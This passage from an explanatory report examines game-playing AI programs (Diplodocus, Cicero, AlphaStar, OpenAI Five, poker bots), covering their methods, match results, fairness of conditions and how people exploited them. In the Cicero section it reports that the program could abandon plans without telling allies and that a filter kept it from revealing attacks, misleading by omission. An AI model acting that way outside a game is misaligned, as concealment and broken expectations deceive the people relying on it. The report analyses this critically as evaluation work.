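Here πᵢ is the player's strategy, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and *u*ᵢ is the player's expected score. The human-like strategy τᵢ comes from a network trained to imitate people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each action, the player's probability is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the human-like one, and *D* is the sum of these products. It is zero if the two strategies are identical.

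Suppose France can either support Germany or attack it. People in France's position support Germany 90% of the time. Supporting Germany leads to an expected final score of 0.20, and attacking leads to 0.22. A program that made each choice as often as people do would therefore score 0.202 on average and incur no penalty.

If France always attacks, *D* is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. With a high λ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, so always attacking is worth −0.01, far less than copying people. With a low λ of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0023, so always attacking is worth about 0.218, more than copying people.

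The best strategy is usually a mixture. It gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(action) × exp(expected score / λ)

With λ at 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × *e*² = 6.65 for supporting and 0.1 × *e*²·² = 0.90 for attacking, so France attacks 12% of the time.

| λ | France supports Germany | France attacks Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (high penalty) | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.001 (low penalty) | almost never | almost always |

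The expected scores also depend on what Germany does, and Germany's best choice depends on what France does. piKL therefore calculates a strategy for every player, updates the expected scores, and repeats this many times. With a suitable λ, it predicts human moves at least as well as pure imitation and plays much better.

Diplodocus used a version of piKL in which λ varies. It modeled other players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, a range that includes people who care almost only about their score and people who play much like the average person. It normally chose its own orders with the lowest value. As Germany in the example, it would allow for both a loyal France and a treacherous one and pick the orders that scored best against that mixture.

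### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in the tournament, one trained with a higher range of penalties and the other with a lower range. The fourth program, BRBot, calculated the best reply to players who behave exactly as the imitation network predicts. The table shows the programs and the top-ranked person, with standard errors in percentage points. The ranking adjusts for the strength of the opponents and for which countries each participant played.

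| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Top-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Diplodocus-High finished 14 points ahead of DORA, a lead of 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. Its lead over BRBot could easily have been luck, but both versions of Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot in a larger test against other programs.

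Diplodocus led the top-ranked person by only two points, with a standard error of about seven. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show it to be better than the best human players. The expert reviewers all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", and another, who had seen a different set of seven games, called it "very weak". Diplodocus was an expert no-press player, and possibly better than anyone in the tournament.

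### How Cicero negotiated

Cicero extended piKL to full-press Diplomacy. Its messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. A model trained to imitate players can write like them, but it won't necessarily propose good moves. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore controlled the model with "intents". An intent specifies the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it is trying to get the recipient to make. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the model might ask Italy for that support.

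The recorded games didn't include intents, and the players' actual orders were an unreliable substitute because people lie and change their minds. The researchers trained a separate model on conversations that seemed truthful, and used it to work out which moves each message implied. They then trained the dialogue model to write each message from those moves. During play, Cicero supplied the moves itself:

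1. Predict every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far, using a network trained on human games.
2. Improve these predictions with piKL, allowing for the fact that players can't see each other's private messages.
3. Choose Cicero's own orders. For the recipient, choose the orders that help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly accept.
4. Give these orders to the dialogue model as an intent and generate several possible messages.
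5. Discard messages that fail any of the filters, and send one of the rest.
6. Repeat the planning whenever a message arrives or goes out. When time runs out, play the latest orders.

One group of filters caught 83% of nonsense messages in a small test. Another removed messages that didn't match the intent. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and rejected those that would hurt Cicero, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim.

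Giving Cicero's language model intents and information about the board made its messages noticeably better. Experts judged unfiltered messages for 126 situations. They judged that 87% of Cicero's messages fitted the state of the game, compared with 62% for a model that saw only the conversation. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as particularly good, compared with 21% of the other model's.

Planning also protected Cicero from false claims that it had agreed to something. In an example from Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), a player thanks the program for agreeing to leave Paris when it never agreed to leave. In human games, people usually write this only after a real agreement, so a program that only imitates them might leave.

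Suppose the imitation network predicts a 90% chance that a human would leave and a 10% chance that they would stay, and the expected scores are 0.20 for leaving and 0.22 for staying. For its final choice, Cicero added λ times the logarithm of the human probability to each expected score, with λ set to 0.003. This gives just under 0.200 for leaving and 0.213 for staying, so Cicero stays. It would leave only if the expected score for staying were less than about 0.007 higher than for leaving.

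### The 40 league games

Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between August and October 2022. Negotiation turns lasted five minutes, and its opponents didn't know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked second of the 19 participants who played at least five games and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

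Cicero's average score was 25.8%, which is 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. Meta emphasised that Cicero had scored more than double the human average, but the scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's high score also lowered the average of its six opponents, to 12.4%.

Forty games also leave a wide margin of error. If Cicero's scores varied as much from game to game as Diplodocus's did, the standard error of its average score would be about 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 17% to 35%. So Cicero was very probably better than the average league player, but its score isn't precise enough to compare it with the strongest players.

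The tournament win adds little evidence. Each of the 21 participants could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. Anyone who played all six had more chances at high scores than someone who played three, and only six participants played five or more games.

Cicero's results are those of a strong human player, but they don't show that it was superhuman. One regular participant in its league ranked above it, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only "human-level" performance. They also note that Cicero considered how its messages would affect the current turn, but not how they might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game.

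### Did it win by talking?

Meta wrote that Cicero negotiated so well that people often preferred working with it to working with other people. A good league score doesn't prove this, because a player with excellent tactics could win even with mediocre messages.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate Cicero's skill at negotiation from its skill at strategy. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. In different games, those three could use language freely, send only messages about moves, or send only random messages from old human games. Copies that sent messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 supply centres over copies that sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

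Conversation therefore made little difference when Cicero played itself. But copies of Cicero plan in similar ways, so they may have less need to talk. A person who receives random messages would probably look for another ally, so the experiment can't show how much conversation helped Cicero in the league.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, which they say "strongly suggests" superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. They would have won at least 20 only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was probably better than these opponents, but by a smaller margin than 20 wins in 24 games suggests. The copies may also have cooperated better with each other than with people.

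To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the conversation began. They counted an attempt to persuade as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. People and Cicero both attempted to persuade in about 8% of their messages.

| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
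| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people, which counts against Meta's claim. However, these players knew that a program was taking part and became fairly good at identifying it, so some may have ignored good suggestions because they came from Cicero. Players in the league would have had less reason to do so.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". Its messages had to match the orders it planned when it sent them, which made deliberate false promises unlikely. But it could change those plans after every message and did not have to tell an ally. As in the Paris example, a small expected gain could lead it to act against what the conversation had led others to expect. It could also mislead by omission, because a filter kept it from revealing its attacks.

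Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare players' promises with their final orders. They detected broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. The software missed promises about general alliances, and only about half of the cases it flagged were real, so the figures are weak evidence that Cicero kept its word more often than people did.

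The players, however, had the impression that Cicero lied more than people did. They marked 14% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7% of those from other people. They were poor at spotting lies, correctly identifying only five in 2,276 messages between people. They also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5% of their own messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

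Cicero's dialogue model is small by the standards of 2026, and a newer language model might be more persuasive. Games between language models can't show whether this is true, because a program can play well among copies of itself and still fail with people, as DORA did.

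## Did the programs play the same game as their human opponents?

In poker and Diplomacy, the programs played by rules people also use. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had advantages in how they saw and controlled their games, and OpenAI also removed parts of Dota 2.

Some of these conditions only narrow a claim of superhuman play. A program that beats everyone at chess without castling is superhuman at that version of chess, but may not be at ordinary chess. Other conditions weaken the claim. If the program also gets two moves for each of its opponent's, its wins are poor evidence of skill even at chess without castling.

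The table compares the main matches. APM stands for actions per minute, the usual measure of a StarCraft player's speed.

| Program | Removed or fixed | What it saw | Speed | Scripted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, 2017 | Two players, equal stacks reset after each hand | Its own cards, public cards and bets | No advantage from speed | No decisions during play |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | One race, one map | All visible parts of the map at once | 350 ms average delay, bursts of about 500 APM | No decisions during play |
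| AlphaStar, ladder, 2019 | Nothing | One camera view at a time, as data | At most 22 actions in five seconds | No decisions during play |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 100 of 117 heroes, items that control several units | Everything its team could see, as data | 217 ms average reaction time | Purchases, ability upgrades, choice of active items, courier |
| Cicero, 2022 | Short turns, text messages only | The board and its own conversations | Five-minute negotiation turns | Checks on its messages |

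### Poker stacks and Diplomacy deadlines

Fast, accurate clicking doesn't help in poker, and the programs had only the information a person in their seat would have. But Libratus and DeepStack played a restricted game, with one opponent at a time and both players starting every hand with 200 big blinds. In an ordinary cash game, players carry their winnings and losses into the next hand. A player with 10 big blinds left mostly decides whether to bet everything at once, while a player with 200 has to plan for several rounds of betting.

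Libratus and the professionals always started with the same fixed number of chips. The match therefore doesn't show how Libratus would have done with other stacks, but its result still holds for the stacks they used.

The professionals bet play money and competed for prizes, so they may have taken more risks than they would with their own money. The format also left out some skills that matter to a professional's income, such as finding tables with weak players. In the first Pluribus experiment, the professionals usually played at four tables at once. Online professionals often do this, but it divides their attention and doesn't affect the program, so it slightly weakens the comparison.

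Cicero played the full seven-player game, so its results cover much more of Diplomacy than DORA's superhuman play at the two-player version. The main restriction in Cicero's games was the five-minute limit on negotiation, which gave a person who wanted to negotiate with all six opponents 50 seconds for each, including reading and typing. Cicero's results apply mainly to fast games, because slower games give people more time to compare what different players have told them and notice contradictions.

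Like most of AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, Cicero's opponents didn't know that they were playing a program. This kept them from refusing an alliance just because a machine had proposed it, but also from looking for a machine's weaknesses. Both results therefore apply only to play against unprepared people.

### How an average hides a burst

DeepMind defended AlphaStar's first matches with figures that suggest the program was slower than the two professionals it played. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quotes DeepMind as saying that AlphaStar also took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it saw.

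But an average doesn't show when a player acts quickly. Suppose two players each make 2,400 actions in a ten-minute game that includes three ten-second fights. One plays at a steady 240 APM, while the other plays at 600 APM during the fights and about 220 APM the rest of the time.

| | Steady player | Player with bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Average APM over the game | 240 | 240 |
| APM outside the fights | 240 | 221 |
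| APM in the fights | 240 | 600 |
| Total actions in the fights | 120 | 300 |

During fights, when orders matter most, the second player gives two and a half times as many as the steady player. If half of the steady player's actions in those fights are just repeated clicks, the second player gives five times as many useful orders.

Those extra orders can decide a fight. Suppose ten soldiers each die at 100 points of damage, and the enemy deals 900 points in total, attacking one soldier at a time. If the player does nothing, nine soldiers die. If the player pulls each one back after 90 points, so that the enemy has to choose a new target, all ten survive.

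Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at when AlphaStar and MaNa acted fastest in their second game. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and peaked at 495 over five seconds, while MaNa averaged 270 and peaked at 615. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders, whereas AlphaStar's came in the fight that probably won it the game.

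Korzekwa then examined 15 matches between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350. He couldn't confidently say that anyone had exceeded 450 in combat except by repeating clicks or ordering units to be produced. One professional won a match with a combat peak of only about 215. In its five games against MaNa, AlphaStar had 14 five-second periods of combat in which it averaged more than 400 APM, and in six of them it averaged more than 500.

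AlphaStar was also more precise. It specified units and map coordinates directly, so it couldn't click on the wrong soldier. Even at the same number of actions per minute, it would have had better control than a person with a mouse.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to show than many critics thought. He wasn't an expert player, had to judge which moments counted as combat, and used software that could misplace actions by a few seconds. These problems make individual peaks uncertain, but probably don't explain the whole difference.

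### Was it only speed?

Fast clicking alone doesn't beat professionals. In 2017, the program TSCMOO performed 19,000 actions per minute in the original StarCraft and still lost to Song Byung-gu. In both that game and StarCraft II, which AlphaStar played, a program also has to build a strong economy, produce suitable units and choose when to fight. AlphaStar did these things well enough to get into fights that its superior control could win.

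Speed is also partly a mental skill. MaNa's peak of 615 APM shows that he could press keys faster than he usually did in combat, so deciding what to do may have slowed him down more than his fingers did. An expert can respond sooner than a beginner because he recognises situations that the beginner has to think about.

This argument explains only part of the gap, because some actions are physically much easier than others. In Korzekwa's example, Serral made about 100 actions in ten seconds, around a third of them by holding down a key to repeat an order. Clicking accurately on a series of moving units takes longer, even for someone who already knows which ones to choose.

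Canaan and colleagues report another reply, from a commentator named Huang, who argued that DeepMind wanted methods that would help with real-world problems, so it was good that AlphaStar found a strategy that used its strengths. That is a reason to value the method, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar planned better than MaNa. Korzekwa thought the matches meant that either AlphaStar could plan ahead and balance competing priorities, or StarCraft required less of this than people had assumed.

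The matches are therefore good evidence that AlphaStar could beat a strong professional with the controls it had, but weak evidence that it would have won with human speed and accuracy.

### The camera and the 22-action limit

The first AlphaStar agents could also see more of the map at once than a human player. A person sees about one screen at a time and has to move the camera to look elsewhere and remember what is happening in the rest of the map. The agents could follow and control groups of units in different places at once, and Korzekwa says they did so very effectively against MaNa.

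The prototype that lost to MaNa in January 2019 had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. It seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army. But it had trained for only about as long as the agents that played TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. The shorter training could explain the defeat even if the camera made no difference.

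DeepMind then set stricter speed limits with help from TLO. According to DeepMind, the version that played on the ladder could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, including camera movements. A single AlphaStar action could select a unit, give it an order and choose a target, which counts as up to three actions in the game's APM figure. The limit works out at 264 AlphaStar actions per minute, or up to 792 APM in theory.

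In practice, AlphaStar seems to have been much slower than that. Korzekwa looked at recordings of games that players believed they had played against it. The highest peaks he found were about 380 APM, and they didn't occur in combat.

TLO said that AlphaStar had "excellent and precise control" but that playing it felt "very fair". His view deserves some weight because he had also played the earlier version, but it isn't independent, since DeepMind lists him as a member of the AlphaStar team.

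The ladder version still received its camera view as data instead of an image and couldn't misclick. These advantages justify rating its play slightly lower than its results suggest. But the new conditions removed the strongest objections to the first matches, and DeepMind no longer restricted the races or maps. AlphaStar's Grandmaster ranking is therefore better evidence of expert play than its 5–0 win over MaNa.

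### What OpenAI removed from Dota 2

OpenAI Five began with a much smaller version of Dota 2 than professionals play. The table shows how the restrictions changed, based on the original list from the esports site Upcomer, OpenAI's rules for August 2018, and the final conditions in the paper by Berner and colleagues.

| | June 2018 | 5 August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | Same five for both teams | Chosen from 18 | Chosen from 17 of 117 |
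| Couriers | One per hero, invulnerable | One per hero, invulnerable | One per team, could die |
| Wards, Roshan, invisibility | Removed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summoned units and illusions | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Other items | Six banned | Some banned | Allowed |
| Average reaction time | 80 ms | 200 ms | 217 ms |

Wards are items that let a team see part of the map, so removing them changes how players gather information. When OpenAI announced the program in June 2018, it acknowledged that wards and the monster Roshan were central to professional play. The program's early wins over amateurs and semi-professionals therefore came in a very different game.

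The invulnerable couriers simplified the game, but they also favoured OpenAI Five, whose constant attacks depended on them. Both teams had these couriers, but OpenAI Five had practised with them, while its opponents had spent their careers playing without them. The August win over former professionals is therefore weaker evidence of skill, but the win over OG is unaffected because OG played with the normal courier.

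The smaller choice of heroes had a similar effect in April 2019, because OG normally played with all 117 while OpenAI Five had trained with only a small selection. The smaller choice also let the program compare every possible pair of line-ups before choosing its heroes. All 117 heroes would give about 22 quadrillion pairs, too many to check one by one, so OpenAI would have needed another way to choose.

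Berner and colleagues tested whether more heroes would make the game much harder to learn. Training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than training with 17, but the test covered just the early stages of training, and the researchers measured progress in games with only five heroes. OpenAI tried to add heroes before the OG match, but the program didn't reach professional level with them in time. The 17-hero limit therefore narrows the claim to a small part of Dota 2, and weakens it somewhat because the program had much more relevant practice.

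The ban on items that control several units probably matters less. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* says that OpenAI disabled summons and illusions because its system didn't know how to use them. A fast program might have become very good at controlling extra units, so it isn't clear that the ban helped OpenAI Five against OG.

OpenAI Five used hand-written rules to buy most items and upgrade each hero's abilities in a fixed order, move items between a hero's active slots and backpack, and control the courier. Human players can change these choices to suit the enemy team. Berner and colleagues think the program could have become stronger by learning to make these choices itself. OpenAI Five still beat OG, but the rules are a reason to give its learning method less credit for the victory.

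### Reaction time in Dota 2

OpenAI Five observed the game on every fourth frame. The game kept running while the network chose an action, so the action took effect only after the next observation. The program therefore responded to an event five to eight frames later, depending on when the event fell between observations. At 30 frames per second, that is 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217.

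In laboratory tests, people typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. Berner and colleagues note that players probably take longer in Dota 2, where they have more to watch. If an enemy starts a spell that takes 400 milliseconds to cast, OpenAI Five can always respond in time, provided it can see the enemy and has a suitable ability ready. A person who reacts in 250 milliseconds has 150 left to aim and press the right key, but only if they were already looking at that enemy.

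A person also has to click on units to see some of the information the program received automatically. Canaan and colleagues quote a Motherboard article that described the program as playing "like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". Tournament organisers had previously disqualified people for using mice with illegal programmed actions. The five copies of the network didn't send each other messages, but the final version pooled part of each copy's processed information.

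Canaan and colleagues also cite Mike Cook, an AI researcher who watched the program in August 2018. Its average reaction time was then about 200 milliseconds, but Cook thought some of its spell interruptions and combined attacks looked impossible for people. OpenAI, however, saw no change in the program's play when it raised the reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, and attributed the program's strength mainly to teamwork.

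OpenAI Five averaged only 150 to 170 actions per minute in June 2018, but an average can hide bursts of faster play like AlphaStar's. A more serious concern is that OpenAI Five could see every enemy at once and respond accurately, which weakens the claim that its strategy was superhuman. Fast reactions alone can't explain why it beat OG, though, because it already had them when it lost to professionals in August 2018.

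OpenAI said that reaction speed mattered most in one-against-one games. Its program for those games reacted in 67 milliseconds, less than a third of the average for its later team program. The 2017 one-against-one wins are therefore weaker evidence of good decision-making than the team victories.

### Could any match be completely fair?

Canaan and colleagues argue that no match between a person and a machine can be completely fair. They list seven things that can differ: what each side sees, how it acts, its experience, its knowledge of the game, its computing power, its emotions and its common sense. Some of these differences favour people. For example, a person who sees a spider and a coin in an unfamiliar game can guess which to avoid and which to collect, while a program may have to learn this from scratch.

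Equipment rules can make the first two more equal, but the others are harder to separate from skill. People accept that a human opponent may have practised more or may stay calmer under pressure, but the same advantages can seem unfair when a program has played for the equivalent of centuries and never gets nervous.

Giving people the program's resources doesn't make the match fair, because there is no obvious place to stop. A chess player could use the program's library of openings, then extra boards for testing moves, and finally the program itself, which would then be choosing the moves for both sides. Taking resources away from the program has the same problem. Someone could object to its memory, then its calculations, and finally to the fact that it follows instructions at all. By that standard, no program could prove that it had mastered a game. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only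 a machine essentially equivalent to a human being, with a human history of experiences, could provide a completely fair match.

They argue mainly against people who treat a win at one game as proof of human-level intelligence. A program can be called superhuman at a game under stated rules even if the two sides aren't alike in every way, but the claim requires evidence that it didn't win just because it had better controls or because its opponents were unfamiliar with the rules.

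The best way to check is to remove one advantage at a time and see whether the program still wins. DeepMind's tests came closest to this, but they changed several things at once. The January prototype had to use a camera and had less training, while the ladder version had to use a camera, obey a stricter speed limit and play all three races. These results therefore don't show how much each advantage contributed to AlphaStar's first wins.

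## What did people do once they could play against or study the programs?

OG had two games to work out how to beat OpenAI Five, and most of AlphaStar's ladder opponents didn't know they were facing a program. When people had more chances to practise against a program, a few found tactics that worked repeatedly. Researchers also built a simple automatic opponent that beat leading poker programs by huge margins. Players also studied programs to improve their own game. This is now a normal part of training in poker, but the evidence for this in Dota 2 and StarCraft II is anecdotal.

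### Exploits of the 2017 Dota program

In August 2017, the professional Pajkatt beat OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 program with the help of a trap. He got a magic wand, a healing item, early in the game, and OpenAI describes how he tempted the program into a fight and then healed himself. The program was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it hadn't learned to account for the wand.

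Visitors to The International found two more ways to beat the program besides luring its creeps away. Some bought an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made them much faster than the program at the start of the game. This let them get a quick kill, and they needed only one more to win. Others hit the program with three to five damaging spells in quick succession before it had gained a level. This took a lot of skill. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it, even though the program had beaten professionals rated above 8,000.

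OpenAI described all of these exploits on 16 August, so people had found them within days. It thought it could fix them with extra training, as it had with the early wand. But such training fixes only exploits that someone has already found, and OpenAI wrote that its five-a-side program would have to handle strange situations it had never seen.

### Four days of open play

Five days after the match against OG, OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public to find out whether people could exploit the program or beat it reliably. Anyone could play it online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, and together they won 42 games.

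OpenAI Five's win rate of 99.4% includes 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. People often quit when they were losing, and some left as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes.

| | All games | Without abandoned games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 7,257 | 4,117 |
| OpenAI Five's wins | 7,215 | 4,075 |
| OpenAI Five's losses | 42 | 42 |
| Win rate | 99.4% | 99.0% |

People won one game in 173, or one in 98 if abandoned games are left out. Leaving them out probably understates the program's strength, because people would have lost most of the games they abandoned. But including them gives the program wins in some games that people left for technical or personal reasons. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the 99.4% win rate that includes abandoned games alongside the 4,075 wins that remain without them.

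The first human victory came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, but this doesn't seem to have helped most teams. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that three teams had beaten the program in the first 1,000 games. A steady rate of new winners over the whole event would have produced four by then, so there is no clear sign that winning became easier.

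Most of the winners were very good players. GamesBeat gives an average matchmaking rating of 6,500 for the 115 people who beat the program, and 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written programs. The results support him, but at least one team could beat OpenAI Five reliably.

### How one team won ten games in a row

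A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so with its chosen strategy, the team that did this was very probably better than OpenAI Five. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams won three in a row. That doesn't fit the figures from Berner and colleagues, because the four streaks and one win for each of the other 25 teams would give OpenAI Five 44 losses, not 42. Whatever the number of streaks, at least 24 of the 29 teams won only once.

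ONE Esports describes the ten-win team's strategy, which had four parts:

1. Spread out across the map and attack buildings, avoiding large fights.
2. Kill the program's creeps before they reach the base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's heroes could do little without them.
3. Use invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and get away.
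4. Buy items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroy the main building quickly once it is exposed. The program was slow to defend it.

This strategy avoided large group fights, which OpenAI Five was best at and relied on heavily. The program had practised against copies and older versions of itself that relied on them too, so it had probably rarely faced a team that refused to fight.

OG had chosen their line-up on a guess that the program would handle early ambushes and randomness badly. Arena teams could test their guesses over several games, because OpenAI had turned off the program's learning and a tactic that worked once could be tried again on the same version. Libratus, by contrast, had computed fixes to its strategy overnight.

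Not every weakness came from self-play. In a Reddit question-and-answer session during the event, which gwern has preserved, OpenAI's developers explained that the program bought wards, which reveal parts of the map, according to hand-written rules, but the network chose where to place them. It sometimes dropped four in the same place, and one developer suspected that it was making room for more valuable items.

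The program also received no data on where some spells were. One commenter noted that its heroes walked into areas covered by Shrapnel, a damaging spell, and left only after they took damage. A developer agreed that the team had left out some of the available information. Brockman said that more training wouldn't fix the hand-written parts, but that the program could still learn to deal with invisibility. OpenAI retired it from competition without showing whether it could do so.

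### AlphaStar's unprepared opponents

AlphaStar Final lost 29 of its 90 ladder games in 2019, but these losses are less informative about its weaknesses than the Arena games are about OpenAI Five's, because most of AlphaStar's opponents were playing an ordinary game rather than looking for flaws in a program.

According to a reader's comment on Korzekwa's comparison of AlphaStar with human players, AlphaStar's ladder agents rarely scouted, didn't switch to different kinds of units during a game, and sometimes acted confused in ways a person wouldn't. An opponent could exploit these faults by changing their army after AlphaStar had committed to its own, as Serral did in the one game he won at BlizzCon.

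The commenter saw similar mistakes in MaNa's live win, when the program chased his flying transport with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units, instead of building one Phoenix to destroy it. These are one viewer's impressions, but they fit David Churchill's view, in Scientific American, that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't encountered.

In *AlphaStar paper is out*, a discussion on Blizzard's forum, one player argued that AlphaStar's ratings had peaked and would fall quickly once people could study its unusual strategies. The player added that this would be fair, because AlphaStar had learned from 971,000 recordings of human games.

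DeepMind never ran an event like Arena for AlphaStar, but players might have found weaknesses in it if it had. A streamer who played AlphaStar ten times at BlizzCon won seven games, although a strong player might have done this without finding a particular weakness. AlphaStar might still have held up better than OpenAI Five did in Arena, because DeepMind had trained exploiter agents to find its flaws before people could.

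### A simple opponent that beat the poker programs

Researchers can test a poker program more thoroughly if it reveals how likely it is to take each action with every possible hand. Lisý and Bowling used this information in local best response (LBR), the counter-strategy they tried on leading no-limit programs in 2016. LBR works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely.
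2. After each of the opponent's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have taken that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. Estimate what each possible action would win on average, assuming that nobody bets again unless the opponent folds immediately.
4. Choose the action with the highest estimate, or fold if none is above zero.

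If nobody has bet yet in the round, LBR estimates the value of a bet as

*f* × *P* + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*) × *b*]

Here *P* is the pot, *b* is the bet, *f* is the chance that the opponent folds, and *w* is LBR's chance of winning if the opponent calls.

Suppose the pot is $200 and LBR's hand has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth $60. If LBR bets $200, the opponent folds 70% of the time, and LBR wins only 10% of the time when the opponent calls. The bet is then worth $98, so LBR bluffs to exploit the opponent's folding too often. If the opponent folded only half the time and LBR still won 10% of the time when called, the bet would be worth $30 and LBR would check.

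The table shows how much LBR won, in mbb/hand, with different sets of actions. Someone who folds every hand loses 750.

| Program | Fold or call only | Also pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

In the last two columns, LBR only checked or called in the first two betting rounds. When it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start, it won just 619 mbb/hand from Hyperborean 2013, because it made large bets before it had much information about the opponent's hand. Even without betting, LBR won hundreds of mbb/hand from every program in the table.

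Matches between the leading programs hadn't exposed these flaws, because none of the programs was designed to look for another's mistakes.

Most of LBR's winnings came from errors in how the programs grouped their cards. LBR won nearly as much from both versions of Hyperborean when it bet only the sizes they had prepared for, so rounding unusual bets couldn't have caused most of their losses.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that treated every hand separately but had prepared only for pot-sized and all-in bets. LBR lost 536 mbb/hand when it used the same bets, although a perfect opponent limited to those bets would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, LBR won 2,403. So LBR can prove that a program has a serious weakness, but it can't rule one out.

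### Why equilibrium strategies resist these attacks

A program's exploitability is the most that any opponent can win from it on average, so neither LBR nor a team of professionals with years to prepare could win more than 0.986 mbb/hand from Cepheus in the long run. The programs that lost to LBR were near equilibrium only in simplified versions of the game, so they had no similar limit on their losses in the real game.

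Dota 2 is also a zero-sum game between two teams. If the teams swapped sides between games, no opponent could win more than half its games against an equilibrium strategy in the long run. But OpenAI's training method doesn't guarantee that a program will come close to such a strategy.

One reason is that the network learns only from situations that come up in its practice games, whereas counterfactual regret minimisation also improves decisions that the current strategy never reaches. In OpenAI's self-play, if neither team ever bought an early wand, the program did not learn how to respond to one. Randomising the games helped, but only with situations the developers thought to vary.

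OpenAI also used the latest version of its network. Self-play can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the latest version may be exploitable. Practising against older versions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. AlphaStar's exploiter agents searched for weaknesses more actively, but they could miss some too.

Neural networks aren't the problem in themselves, since DeepStack and ReBeL both used them to help calculate approximate equilibria.

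### How poker players study with solvers

Poker players can now buy programs called solvers, such as the well-known PioSOLVER and GTO Wizard, that calculate approximate equilibria. The user typically enters the public cards, the pot, the players' remaining chips, the hands each player might hold and the bet sizes to consider. The solver then works out how often each player should take each action with each hand.

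The betting game between Anna and Ben shows what a player can learn from this. The pot holds 100 chips, and Anna's hand is equally likely to be strong or worthless. The table gives the equilibrium for three bet sizes.

| Anna's bet | Worthless hands she bluffs with | How often Ben calls | Anna's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 67% | 67 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 75 |
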